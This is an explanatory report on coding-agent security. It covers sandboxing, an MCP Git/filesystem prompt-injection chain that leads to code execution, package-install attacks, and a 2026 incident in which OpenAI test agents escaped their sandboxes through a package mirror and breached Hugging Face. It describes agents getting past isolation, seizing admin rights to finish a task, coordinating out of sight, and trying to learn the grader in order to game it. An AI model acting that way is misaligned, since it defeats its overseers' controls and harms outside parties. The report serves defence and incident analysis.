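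| Ask the user every time an action would breach the isolation | Recommended | One approved connection does not authorize the next |
| Keep secrets out of the agent's environment and supply them by a separate mechanism | Recommended | A test finds no passwords in its environment variables |
| Clear out the sandbox over time | Recommended | Old code and secrets do not pile up |

NVIDIA doesn't let the user approve an exception for configuration files when the agent asks. The user has to make the change by hand, which is stricter than ordinary approval but makes sense for a file whose effects may only appear days later.

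The mandatory controls let the agent run arbitrary code but limit the damage it can do. Blocking reads outside the workspace is only recommended, so a test could still read a key elsewhere on the computer and print it. The network block would stop the test from sending the key to a stranger, but the key would now be in the conversation, and in the July tests people talked agents into revealing such things. If anyone else can chat with the agent, the recommended limits on reads and secrets should probably be mandatory too.

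### Narrow tools or a confined shell

Developers disagree about what tools an agent should have. Some favour many narrow, typed tools, which accept only certain kinds of input, such as an invoice number or a date. Others argue that useful agents need to run general commands, so developers should restrict the agent's environment instead.

The case for narrow tools is that a developer can decide in advance what the agent can do. If a tool only accepts an invoice number and returns that invoice, no valid input should make it run a program. The interpreter can check each input before the call, and an auditor can list the possible outcomes. NVIDIA's July advice tells developers to avoid command-line tools wherever possible. Ark offers modest evidence that a few tools can be enough for useful work. It solved eight of ten small programming tasks with its five tools, although Valente ran each task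 only once, on a benchmark built for the purpose.

*Help! My coding agent can run code*, an essay by a developer of the programming assistant Posit Assistant, gives two reasons not to limit a coding agent to narrow tools. First, agents seem to do better with a few tools than with many, especially if those tools can run code. The essay suggests that models have seen far more examples of people writing code than choosing among special-purpose tools, but cites no measurements. Second, people want a coding agent to do whatever they can imagine, including things its developer didn't anticipate. The essay accepts narrow tools for other jobs, such as customer support.

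Ark's tool set looks narrow, but one of its tools runs whatever code the agent has written. A coding agent has trouble checking its work unless it can run new code, and that ability already gives it general execution. Splitting the other tools into narrower ones doesn't change this.

Confinement doesn't require anyone to predict what a command will do, because the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to a process and to everything that process starts. It also spares users the stream of approval requests that they soon stop reading.

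But agents need documentation, software packages and databases, so their sandboxes have exceptions, and each exception can reopen a path. Anthropic warns that allowing access to a broad site such as GitHub may let data leak, because Anthropic's network filter doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. File and network limits also depend on each other. A program that can read keys and reach the network can send the keys out, and one that can change system files may be able to give itself network access.

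Many agents don't come with the sandbox this argument assumes. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, compared their sandboxes in July 2026. It rates Codex's as the most serious investment. Claude Code's is optional, Aider and OpenClaw have none, and Hermes relies on outside environments such as Docker, with no operating-system isolation when it runs locally. Even if a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it when the sandbox cannot start.

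Whether to rely on narrow tools or confinement depends mostly on whether the job requires running new code. An invoice assistant doesn't need to run any, so its developer can use narrow tools and avoid creating an execution path. A coding agent has to run the code it edits, so it needs confinement however few tools it has.

Some products combine the two approaches by running code in a sandbox without secrets and handling actions that need credentials outside it. In the cloud version of Codex, secrets are available while the environment installs its software, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. The agent has no internet access by default. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issue limited credentials for use inside it. OpenAI also restricts its own staff's use of Codex with a network policy that allows expected destinations and requires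 approval for unfamiliar ones.

This division fails if a tool outside the sandbox trusts files that sandboxed code can change. For instance, a narrow tool may accept only a folder name but then load settings from that folder. If those settings can specify a program to run, the sandboxed code can choose what runs outside the sandbox.

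## A Git server and a file server used together

In January 2026, the security company Cyata disclosed an execution path that combined two MCP servers, one for the version-control program Git and one for reading and writing files. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains how an attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent run any program by using both servers.

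Both servers are among the seven reference servers that the Model Context Protocol project publishes to demonstrate the protocol.

### How the path worked

Git keeps a project's history and settings in a hidden folder inside the project folder, which makes the project a repository. Some settings name programs for Git to run, such as the user's preferred program for comparing two versions of a file. Cyata's path had three steps:

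1. The Git server creates a repository in an ordinary folder that the file server can write to.
2. The file server saves a program there and changes the repository's settings so that they name it.
3. The Git server performs a routine operation on the repository, and Git runs the program.

```
file server --writes--> repository settings --Git obeys--> any program
```

Cyata's researchers first tried Git hooks, which are files that Git runs automatically at certain moments. This failed because hooks need execute permission, which the file server couldn't give them. The researchers then searched Git's other features until they found one that didn't need it. An auditor who stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly concluded that the two servers were safe together.

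The built-in file-writing tool that many code editors give their agents could take the place of the file server. Cyata says most setups had one or the other, and that some of these routes have since become more restricted.

This was a demonstration by researchers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no known exploitation of one of the flaws as of December 18, 2025, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Cyata says the flaws worked "on any configuration out of the box". That seems fair for reading and deleting files, but running a program required a separate tool that could write files.

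### Three defects and two features

Cyata found three defects in the Git server. Each has a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw.

| Flaw | What the Git server failed to do | What an attacker could do | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Limit where its creation tool could make a repository | Turn any folder the server could reach into a repository | 2025.9.25 |
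| CVE-2025-68144 | Check the arguments it passed to Git | Overwrite files | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Keep requests inside the repository the user had chosen | Work on other repositories on the same computer | 2025.12.18 |

The unchecked arguments were dangerous because Git accepts options that change what a command does, as well as names, such as the name of a version. Where the server expected a name, an attacker could supply an option that made Git overwrite another file with its output.

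The flaws also combined inside the Git server. An attacker could turn a folder of private keys into a repository and then use the server's ordinary tools to read the keys into the conversation.

The other parts of the execution path worked as their designers intended. The file server wrote text in a folder it had permission to write to, and Git followed the repository's settings. According to the Git manual, some settings "may cause Git to run arbitrary shell commands", but it is generally safe to clone (copy) a stranger's repository because cloning doesn't copy the settings. Git therefore relies on strangers being unable to write the settings of a repository on the user's computer. But a stranger may be able to change those settings through an agent that reads strangers' text and can write files.

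This problem predates MCP servers. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) describes how one user of a shared computer could plant a repository in a folder above another user's work, and Git would apply the planted settings. The code-analysis company Sonar found that developer tools could run an attacker's commands as soon as someone opened a malicious folder, again through Git's settings.

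### The reports and the fixes

Cyata first reported the missing path check and the creation tool to Anthropic on June 24, 2025. By the next day the report had the status "informative", and Cyata says Anthropic didn't initially accept it. Cyata's second report, sent on July 6, covered the unchecked arguments and the path to code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on July 24 and accepted it on September 10. Since the second report contained both a new defect and the dangerous combination, the timeline doesn't show which changed Anthropic's assessment.

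The maintainers fixed the creation flaw by removing the tool, because they meant the server only for existing repositories. OSV's *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* (2025), a copy of the official advisory, lists 2025.7.1 as the last affected version and 2025.9.25 as the fixed one. If the version number reflects the release date, the maintainers removed the tool almost three months before the advisory came out on December 17.

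Since the December fixes, the Git server rejects arguments that look like options and confirms that the remaining ones refer to something real in the repository. It also follows any links in a requested location before comparing that location with the permitted repository.

Published accounts differ on which version fixed the flaws. The original CVE records list 2025.12.17 as the fix for the argument and path flaws but describe it as a future release. The updated advisories, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) and *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), name 2025.12.18. Arghire, in *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure*, credits that version with all three fixes, although the creation tool had been removed in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* gives December 8 as the cut-off, which contradicts the advisories.

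GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) describes another flaw in the same server, which became public in February 2026. The tool that adds files to a repository's next version didn't check that those files were inside the repository, so an agent could add a private file and expose it when it later published the repository. Version 2025.12.18 still has this flaw, and version 2026.1.14 fixes it.

### What the fixes leave open

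The fixes block the execution path Cyata built. But suppose a developer gives both servers access to the same project, as is natural for a coding agent. The project is already a repository, so the agent doesn't need to create one. The file server can change its Git settings, and the Git server can then perform a routine operation inside the permitted repository. Every path check passes and every argument is valid, but Git still runs whatever program the settings specify.

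This second version is an inference from how the components work, since Cyata demonstrated only the version with a new repository. It would fail if the agent software or the file server protected Git's settings. Otherwise, it would work without any of the three defects. Fixing them was still worthwhile, because they let an attacker reach files and folders far outside the project.

Another option is to change Git so that it stops trusting these settings. In 2017, the Git developer Jonathan Nieder proposed a mode in which Git would apply a repository's own settings only if they were on a list of safe ones. He worried that in a shared network folder, the least trusted person with write access might be able to run commands as the most trusted person who worked there. Jeff King, another Git developer, replied that "a ton of config options" can lead to running commands. If developers had to mark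 each dangerous setting, they would probably miss some, and if Git ignored certain settings by default, many users would lose features they relied on. King agreed that a list of safe settings was better than a list of dangerous ones.

Git also can't easily detect that an agent changed the settings. When both servers run under the user's account, files the agent writes belong to the user, just like files the user writes by hand.

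It's more practical to keep the agent from writing to the settings at all, as Codex does by making Git's folder read-only. A sandbox helps only if the Git server runs inside it, because the server starts the program.

### Two scoring systems, one component at a time

Organisations often use severity scores to decide what to fix first. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and belongs to FIRST, a nonprofit that supports security response teams. GitHub used version 4.0 to score the flaws Cyata found. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used version 3.1 and gave every flaw a higher score.

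| Flaw | Version 4.0 (GitHub) | Version 3.1 (NVD) |
|---|---|---|
| Repository creation | 6.5, medium | 8.8, high |
| Unchecked arguments | 6.3, medium | 7.1, high |
| Missing path check | 6.4, medium | 9.1, critical |

The scores depend on judgement even within one version. GitLab gives the missing path check 8.1 under version 3.1, a full point below the NVD. The only difference between their ratings is that GitLab thinks the attack needs some action by a user and the NVD doesn't. (In January, The Hacker News appears to have swapped the scores for the argument and path flaws.)

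Version 4.0 also scores damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to "subsequent" systems, meaning others affected as a result. GitHub assigned all the damage from these flaws to subsequent systems and none to the Git server. Using version 3.1, the NVD rated the damage as confined to the vulnerable component's own domain. This difference probably explains much of the gap, though the two versions' formulas differ too.

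According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the new scale's designers grouped about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets. Experts judged which sets were more severe, and an algorithm used in chess rankings put the sets in order. A score of 6.5 therefore reflects where experts placed flaws with similar ratings, so adding it to another server's score wouldn't measure the danger of the pair.

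FIRST also says the base score, which databases usually publish, measures severity rather than risk and doesn't depend on where the software runs. Users are supposed to adjust it for their own systems, and the NVD doesn't do this for them. The creation flaw therefore has the same published score of 6.5 whether the Git server runs alone or beside a file server, although Cyata's path to code execution requires both.

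The category of subsequent systems could capture some of this. GitHub gave the creation flaw the highest impact ratings for such systems, perhaps with code execution in mind. But the public record doesn't mention code execution or the file server, the other tool that made the flaw worse. The only effect it describes is that the affected folders became available for later Git operations. CISA rated the technical impact as "partial".

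OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) and OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) describe two flaws in the file server, both public since July 2025 and both scored 7.3 under CVSS 4.0. Each could let the server reach files outside its permitted folders. Cyata's path didn't need either flaw, because the file server only had to write where it was already allowed to. If both had been fixed, the server would have had no flaw left to score, but it would still have supplied an essential step in the path.

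FIRST's guide discusses chains, in which one attack exploits several vulnerabilities, but this helps only when each step exploits a defect. If both servers work as designed and the danger comes from using them together, there may be no vulnerability to assign a number or score to.

### Who should have reviewed the pair

The MCP project supplied both servers, and its instructions, which Claude Marketplaces reproduces, include a sample configuration that lists them side by side. The project's security policy describes the reference servers as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and offers no rewards for finding flaws in them. Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, told The Hacker News that developers are expected to copy this Git server. The disclaimer is reasonable for experimental code, but a supplier who shows users how to run two servers together should at least test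 that combination.

Such testing wouldn't cover tools from different suppliers, such as the Git server and a code editor's built-in file tool, but each supplier can document what its tools assume. The Git server's supplier could warn in its documentation that anyone able to change a repository's settings may be able to choose a program for Git to run. Someone combining the server with a file tool would then know what to protect without studying Git's features.

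The developer of the host application, which connects the agent to the servers, is better placed to catch the combination. The host has the complete list of tools in a session, so it could warn about known dangerous pairs or protect Git's settings by default. Asking the user to approve each action is a weaker check. In Cyata's path, a user might see requests to create a repository, save a few text files and add one of them to Git, all ordinary steps in programming.

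Cyata advises users to audit which servers they run together. The advice is sound, although Cyata sells products for controlling agents and so benefits when customers worry about this. But many users lack the knowledge to follow it. To recognise this path, they would have to know that Git's settings can start programs, and even Cyata's specialists needed more than one attempt to find a setting that worked. In a company, a security team could review each tool set once, before anyone installs it. An individual who adds servers one at a time has no such team and has to review the combination alone.

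## Permission to install software packages

Coding agents often need packages, bundles of code that other people have published for reuse. JavaScript programmers get most of theirs from npm, a public registry, and Python programmers use PyPI, another registry. Besides letting an agent download files, permission to install packages usually lets the packages' authors run code with the rights of the agent's account. NVIDIA's red team therefore treats this permission as arbitrary command execution once an attacker can influence the input.

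### What happens during an installation

Suppose the online shop's agent has to produce invoices as PDF files, and installs a package that can do this:

1. The package manager, the program that handles installations, looks up the name in a registry and chooses a version. It repeats this for every package that the PDF package depends on, and for their dependencies in turn.
2. It downloads all of them.
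3. It may run code from the packages, for example to build a component for this type of computer.
4. The shop's code imports the PDF package, which means loading it for use. This runs the package's top-level code, even if the shop never calls any of its functions.
5. The shop calls the package's functions to create an invoice, which runs more of its code.

An agent that requests one package may install code written by dozens of authors. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites an estimate that installing the average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 third-party packages.

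Whether code runs during installation depends on the package's format. An npm package can include scripts that the npm package manager runs before, during or after installation. Until July 2026, npm ran these automatically for every dependency, with the user's full permissions. Only 2.2% of npm packages have such scripts, but one anywhere among the dependencies was enough for code to run during installation.

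Python packages come in two main formats, source distributions and wheels. A source distribution contains source code and build instructions, which the installer runs. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), a study of 370 Python packages, describes attackers who put their own code in the setup file or replace a standard build step. A wheel is already built, so the installer only copies its files into place.

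| Format | Author's code that runs during installation | Author's code that runs on import |
|---|---|---|
| npm package | Its scripts, if it has any and the settings allow them | Top-level code |
| Python source distribution | Build instructions | Top-level code |
| Python wheel | Normally none | Top-level code |

Attackers usually design malicious packages to run their code during installation. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that 94.4% of the malicious PyPI packages it analysed did this, while 4.2% ran it on import. GitHub, which runs npm, says install scripts let malware spread quickly because the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to use the package.

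### Turning off installation scripts

Version 12 of npm no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the user approves them, GitHub announced in July in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). GitHub had called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026).

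By default, the new version also does not fetch dependencies from Git repositories. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a package from a Git repository could include a settings file naming the program npm should use as Git, and npm would run that program even if the user had turned scripts off. Cyata's path through the Git server relied on the same kind of weakness.

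npm stores the user's approvals in the project's main configuration file, which also lists its dependencies. An agent that can edit this file may therefore be able to approve a script itself. Making the file read-only would prevent that, but it would also stop the agent from adding packages, so a person or a separate program has to check changes to the approvals.

Even when all installation scripts are disabled, a package still runs its author's code once it is used. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked coding agents to set up a project and check the result by importing its main module. In one scenario, the researchers' test package did nothing during installation, so blocking installation code would have made no difference. When the agent imported the package, it sent the names of the computer's environment variables to a server the researchers controlled,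 and the agent reported that the setup was complete. An agent usually tests its work right away, while a person may leave a new package unused for days.

Legitimate packages can also be a risk. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (2026) traces bugs in such packages that take effect when a program imports them.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model for code many times, note the names it invents, and publish malware under one of them. Anyone who later follows the same recommendation installs the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

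*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of these names. The researchers gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript, some taken from Stack Overflow and others written by a language model from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. To find out which packages each sample needed, the researchers looked for installation commands and also asked the model that had written the code. They then compared the package names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

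Of 2.23 million package recommendations made by models, 19.7% were for packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names.

An attacker benefits only if a model repeats its mistake. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Many of these errors are therefore consistent enough for an attacker to predict.

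These models are now old, but in April 2026 Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). The newer models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned, close to the commercial models' rate in 2024. DeepSeek's open model did about as well as the others. The comparison over time is rough, because Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements instead of asking the models for them. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

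All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. However, of 2,282 invented names, only 25 appeared on a registry within about six months. Churilov confirmed malware in one of those 25 but did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malware the registries had already removed.

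Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that they invented 24.7% of Python package names on average. Giving the models relevant information before they answered cut this to 11.5%. Churilov didn't test agents, which can often look up a package before installing it, so his rates may overstate the problem for them.

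Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may have already registered an invented name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the suspect names they flagged were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

An agent can also publish a malicious package. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 published one on PyPI during a misconfigured evaluation, and that the package ran on 15 real systems.

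### Setup instructions that point to the wrong package

An agent can also install an unwanted package by following instructions in a project's documentation. Bagmar and Saraf tested this with twelve scenarios in which an attacker had changed only files such as the setup guide or the list of dependencies. They used nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls. The request to set up the project didn't mention security.

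Every combination caught obvious misspellings of package names in at least 29 of 30 runs. Names that differed from the real one only in punctuation, such as a missing hyphen, were harder to catch. Claude Opus 4.8 caught them every time, while the coding tool Cursor installed them in 28 of 30 runs.

Most agents usually did not question where a package came from. When the instructions added an untrusted registry on the same computer, eight of the nine combinations caught it in at most three of ten runs. Developers often add registries for legitimate reasons, so the instruction looks routine. The nine combinations also installed package versions with publicly known security flaws in all 270 runs. Opus often mentioned the flaw, but only after installing the package.

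The same model could behave very differently in another harness. Opus caught the local registry in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the registry was at an external address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed it in all ten runs in Claude Code and caught it in all ten in Copilot. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the differences to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command and Copilot's built-in security instructions. An organisation that tests a model in one harness therefore can't assume the result holds in another.

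The agents often had the knowledge they needed. Telling Sonnet to check versions for known flaws raised its refusals of one sample package from two in ten to ten in ten. But warnings about names and sources didn't make OpenAI's models check versions. Instructions seem to help only with the problems they cover, so their writers have to anticipate each one.

*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) considers a longer-lasting version of this attack. An attacker could alter a "skill", a reusable set of instructions that an agent may load for a type of task, so that the agent favours a certain package whenever it writes code.

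### How far one installation can spread

Choosing the right package from the right registry doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the package itself. In November 2025, a worm (malware that copies itself) spread through npm this way. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) describes how it worked. The worm added a script to a legitimate package, and npm ran the script when someone installed that package. The script searched the computer and its cloud accounts for credentials and posted them in a public GitHub repository. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it infected up to 100 of the victim's own packages and released them as new versions:

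```
installation --runs--> script --steals--> publishing token --infects--> more packages
```

New Zealand's NCSC reported almost 500 infected packages on November 25 in a government alert, *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). Datadog later combined lists from several security companies and counted 796 packages and 1,092 versions. Before the attack, people downloaded these packages more than 20 million times a week in total, but they would have downloaded infected versions far less often. Datadog estimates that the worm exposed data from over 500 GitHub users in more than 150 organisations, and considers this a lower bound. If the worm could neither steal credentials nor spread, it tried to delete the user's files.

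The worm needed an account that could both install and publish packages, but it didn't need an AI agent. Many developers' accounts can do both, and so can any agent that runs under one. A developer who approves an agent's request to install a package probably isn't thinking about the packages they have published, but an install script can reach those too.

Version 12 of npm would have blocked the worm's script by default. A similar worm could instead put its code in the package's main file, which runs when someone imports the package, though it would probably spread more slowly.

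### Controls on dependencies

Several package tools changed their default settings in 2025 and 2026. The dates below come from GitHub and Stephane Robert's blog.

| Tool | New default | Since |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm, an alternative to npm | Dependencies' scripts don't run | January 2025 |
| pnpm | New releases wait 24 hours | April 2026 |
| npm | Dependencies' scripts don't run; no dependencies from Git or other remote addresses | July 2026 |
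| Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies | Ordinary updates wait three days | July 2026 |

npm has offered a waiting period since February 2026, but users have to turn it on. Waiting gives researchers and automated scanners time to find malware before most people install it. The November worm's packages were typically available for hours, so a delay of a day or more would probably have protected most users. It wouldn't help against malware that goes unnoticed for longer, such as a package that an attacker registered months ago under an invented name. It also delays urgent fixes, which is why Dependabot exempts security updates.

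A lockfile protects the packages a project already uses. It records each package's exact version and a hash computed from its contents. If an attacker replaces the package, the hash no longer matches and the package manager refuses to install it. But when an agent adds a new package, the package manager records the hash of whatever it downloads, so malware gets a valid entry too.

Fixed versions also become outdated. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study of 117,062 dependency changes in which agents chose versions with known flaws 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that blocks outdated versions before an agent adds them to a project. However, an up-to-date version can still be malicious, as the worm's new releases were.

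An organisation can also keep a list of approved packages. This blocks packages with invented or misspelled names if the list covers dependencies of dependencies and specifies where each package must come from. In another of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, a project needed an in-house package, so its instructions added a second registry. That registry also offered a package with the same name as a popular testing package but a higher version number, so the package manager chose it. A list of names alone would have allowed this. Even a complete list would allow an approved package that an attacker has since taken over, unless the list also fixes the version and hash.

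Bagmar and Saraf recommend a program that checks every package's name, source and version before installation, and report that it closes most of the gaps they found. The program works the same way in every run, unlike instructions to the model. Other tools block packages listed in a database of known malware, so they miss malware that no one has found yet.

All of these controls try to keep bad packages out. Installing packages in a separate environment without credentials limits the damage when one gets in. The worm would have found no publishing token or passwords there, and could have deleted only the environment's own files.

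Installation code runs before the agent does any work. The cloud version of Codex removes secrets before the agent starts, but a malicious script in a package installed during setup might read them first.

The separation also has to last as long as the package is in use. If a developer installs a package in a sealed environment, then copies the finished project to a laptop or a company server, the package's code runs there on the next import, with access to the credentials on that machine. A sealed environment also still needs a source of packages, usually a mirror, which is then one of the few outside services that code in the environment can reach.

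## A package mirror that became a route out of a sandbox

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had placed the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. They got out through a package mirror, an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

Most of the public record comes from a technical report published in August by OpenAI, the company whose controls failed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, provide a partial check. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to each other. OpenAI could redact their text, and they didn't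 set out to confirm the claims in its report.

### What OpenAI meant the agents to have

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the limits of its models' abilities. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, also took part.

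The tools in this environment varied by task but typically included a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, so agents could run any program they wrote. OpenAI relied on confinement instead of narrow tools, and it controlled the network boundary separately from the containers where the agents worked.

The agents still needed packages, and a container needs an internet connection to download them directly from npm or PyPI. OpenAI therefore ran its own installation of JFrog's Artifactory as a package mirror. The mirror had internet access, and the containers got their packages from it. Some tasks also had a web cache, which gave agents internet content under centrally enforced rules.

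An agent with a shell can send its own requests to the package mirror and try every function the mirror offers, including those a package manager never uses. Helper services like the mirror therefore belong on the list of the agent's tools, though a reviewer would probably write down "install packages" and leave out the mirror.

| Service | What OpenAI meant it to do | What agents also did with it | What this depended on |
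|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Hand out packages | Left files and messages for other agents | A shared credential from OpenAI |
| Package mirror | Fetch packages from public registries | Fetched other material from the internet | Software flaws |
| Web cache | Provide internet content under central rules | Created a repository on Hugging Face | Credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in public |

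The mirror gave the agents two indirect paths:

```
agent --writes--> mirror --serves--> other agents
agent --asks--> mirror --fetches--> internet
```

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work in isolation, but they used the mirror as a message board to trade requests, discoveries and files. OpenAI states that the agents built the original board with credentials it had given them and without exploiting any vulnerability. Internet access through the mirror depended on flaws in its software, some of them previously unknown.

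Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board in the July incident. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part.

### Why agents looked for other functions

The message board began with tasks that agents couldn't finish. On May 8, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it had no way to reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through the mirror, and the attempt left a file there. Four days later, another agent that lacked a protein database file wrote a note on the mirror: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents started finding such notes the next day.

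ExploitGym contained many tasks of this kind. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of its 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

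These are OpenAI's own figures. Wijk and colleagues reached a similar explanation from the transcripts, in which the agents that tried to cheat through the mirror usually had an impossible task. They cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. That share can be higher than OpenAI's 22% because a model might have obtained some correct answers another way.

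OpenAI also found that models allowed more reasoning effort, which is roughly how much text a model may generate while working on a task, were more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the board. Some agents had far larger allowances than OpenAI's products offer. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate because an agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task can keep exploring until its allowance runs out.

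Agents sometimes kept searching after they had found an answer. They soon worked out how to produce the answers ExploitGym asked for, but they had read the paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check their methods. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says its version of the scorer didn't check methods, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

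OpenAI also describes a smaller case from training. An agent had to publish a post on a locally run social media site and make it show a particular time as its last update. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine. It then changed the time without going through the interface.

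OpenAI mentions no software flaw in this case. The browser only needed to display a site and pass on clicks, but it had ambient authority over the whole machine. The person who set up the task could have prevented the outcome by removing that authority, or by noticing that the instructions required something the interface couldn't do.

The agent received a reward for completing the task, and rewards make a model more likely to repeat what it did. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the research model. A blocked task in training can therefore teach a model to look for unintended functions in later tasks. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

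### From the first write to the mirror's removal

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | Agents write a file to the mirror, the earliest such write OpenAI has found |
| May 12 | An agent posts the first request on what becomes the message board |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the mirror |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights over the mirror |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to the activity, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
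| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents brings the mirror down, and OpenAI rebuilds it without the shared credential |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and blocks their access to the mirror |

OpenAI later removed the mirror from this research environment but doesn't say when. The April write appears only in the report's timeline, and the narrative begins with the blocked spreadsheet on May 8.

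Thirteen weeks passed between the first write and the block on July 20. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw agents with unauthorized internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these observations and the June 27 alert as warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI says the board's significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage. It reports no change to what agents could do with the mirror until that outage.

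### What a review of the mirror's functions would have caught

In April, someone could have reviewed the mirror by listing what it could do and comparing that with what the agents needed, without knowing about any hidden flaw.

The product's manual would have supplied much of that list. JFrog's *Repository Management* describes one type of repository that stores an organisation's uploads and another that fetches packages from public registries. JFrog's *Remote Repositories* explains that the fetching type is a proxy, not a mirror. It starts out empty and downloads a package only when a client asks for it. A request from inside the sandbox could therefore cause a connection to the internet, even though the word "mirror" suggests a finished copy.

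According to JFrog's *Permissions*, an account with the "Read" permission can download only packages that Artifactory has already stored. To get a new package from outside, the account needs the "Deploy/Cache" permission, which also allows uploads. Sharif (2024), in *ARTIFACTORY*, describes a developer whose download fails until an administrator adds this permission. An administrator who only wants installations to work may therefore also let agents upload files.

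OpenAI hasn't said which settings it used, so its agents may have gained write access another way. The manual describes several ways to separate the two functions. An administrator can grant Deploy/Cache only for selected repositories, or put a repository in offline mode, where it serves what it already holds and fetches nothing.

A review would probably have turned up three problems:

- Agents could write in a place where other agents could read.
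- Many workloads used the same credential, which makes it hard to tell which agent did what. OpenAI had named poor attribution as one of the risks its controls should address.
- The mirror had internet access and took requests from agents that OpenAI wanted to keep offline.

An audit would almost certainly have missed the unknown flaws, and the auditors might also have chosen too weak a remedy. OpenAI took the obvious step of removing the shared credential in early July, but agents then set up a new message board that needed no credential. Wijk and colleagues mention several other ways agents left messages in the mirror. Some agents had first noticed the others because the mirror's cache showed what the others had fetched. If a shared cache keeps a visible record of requests, agents can communicate through it even when they can't upload files. To prevent this, a designer would have to give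 each agent its own cache or use a store that agents' requests cannot change.

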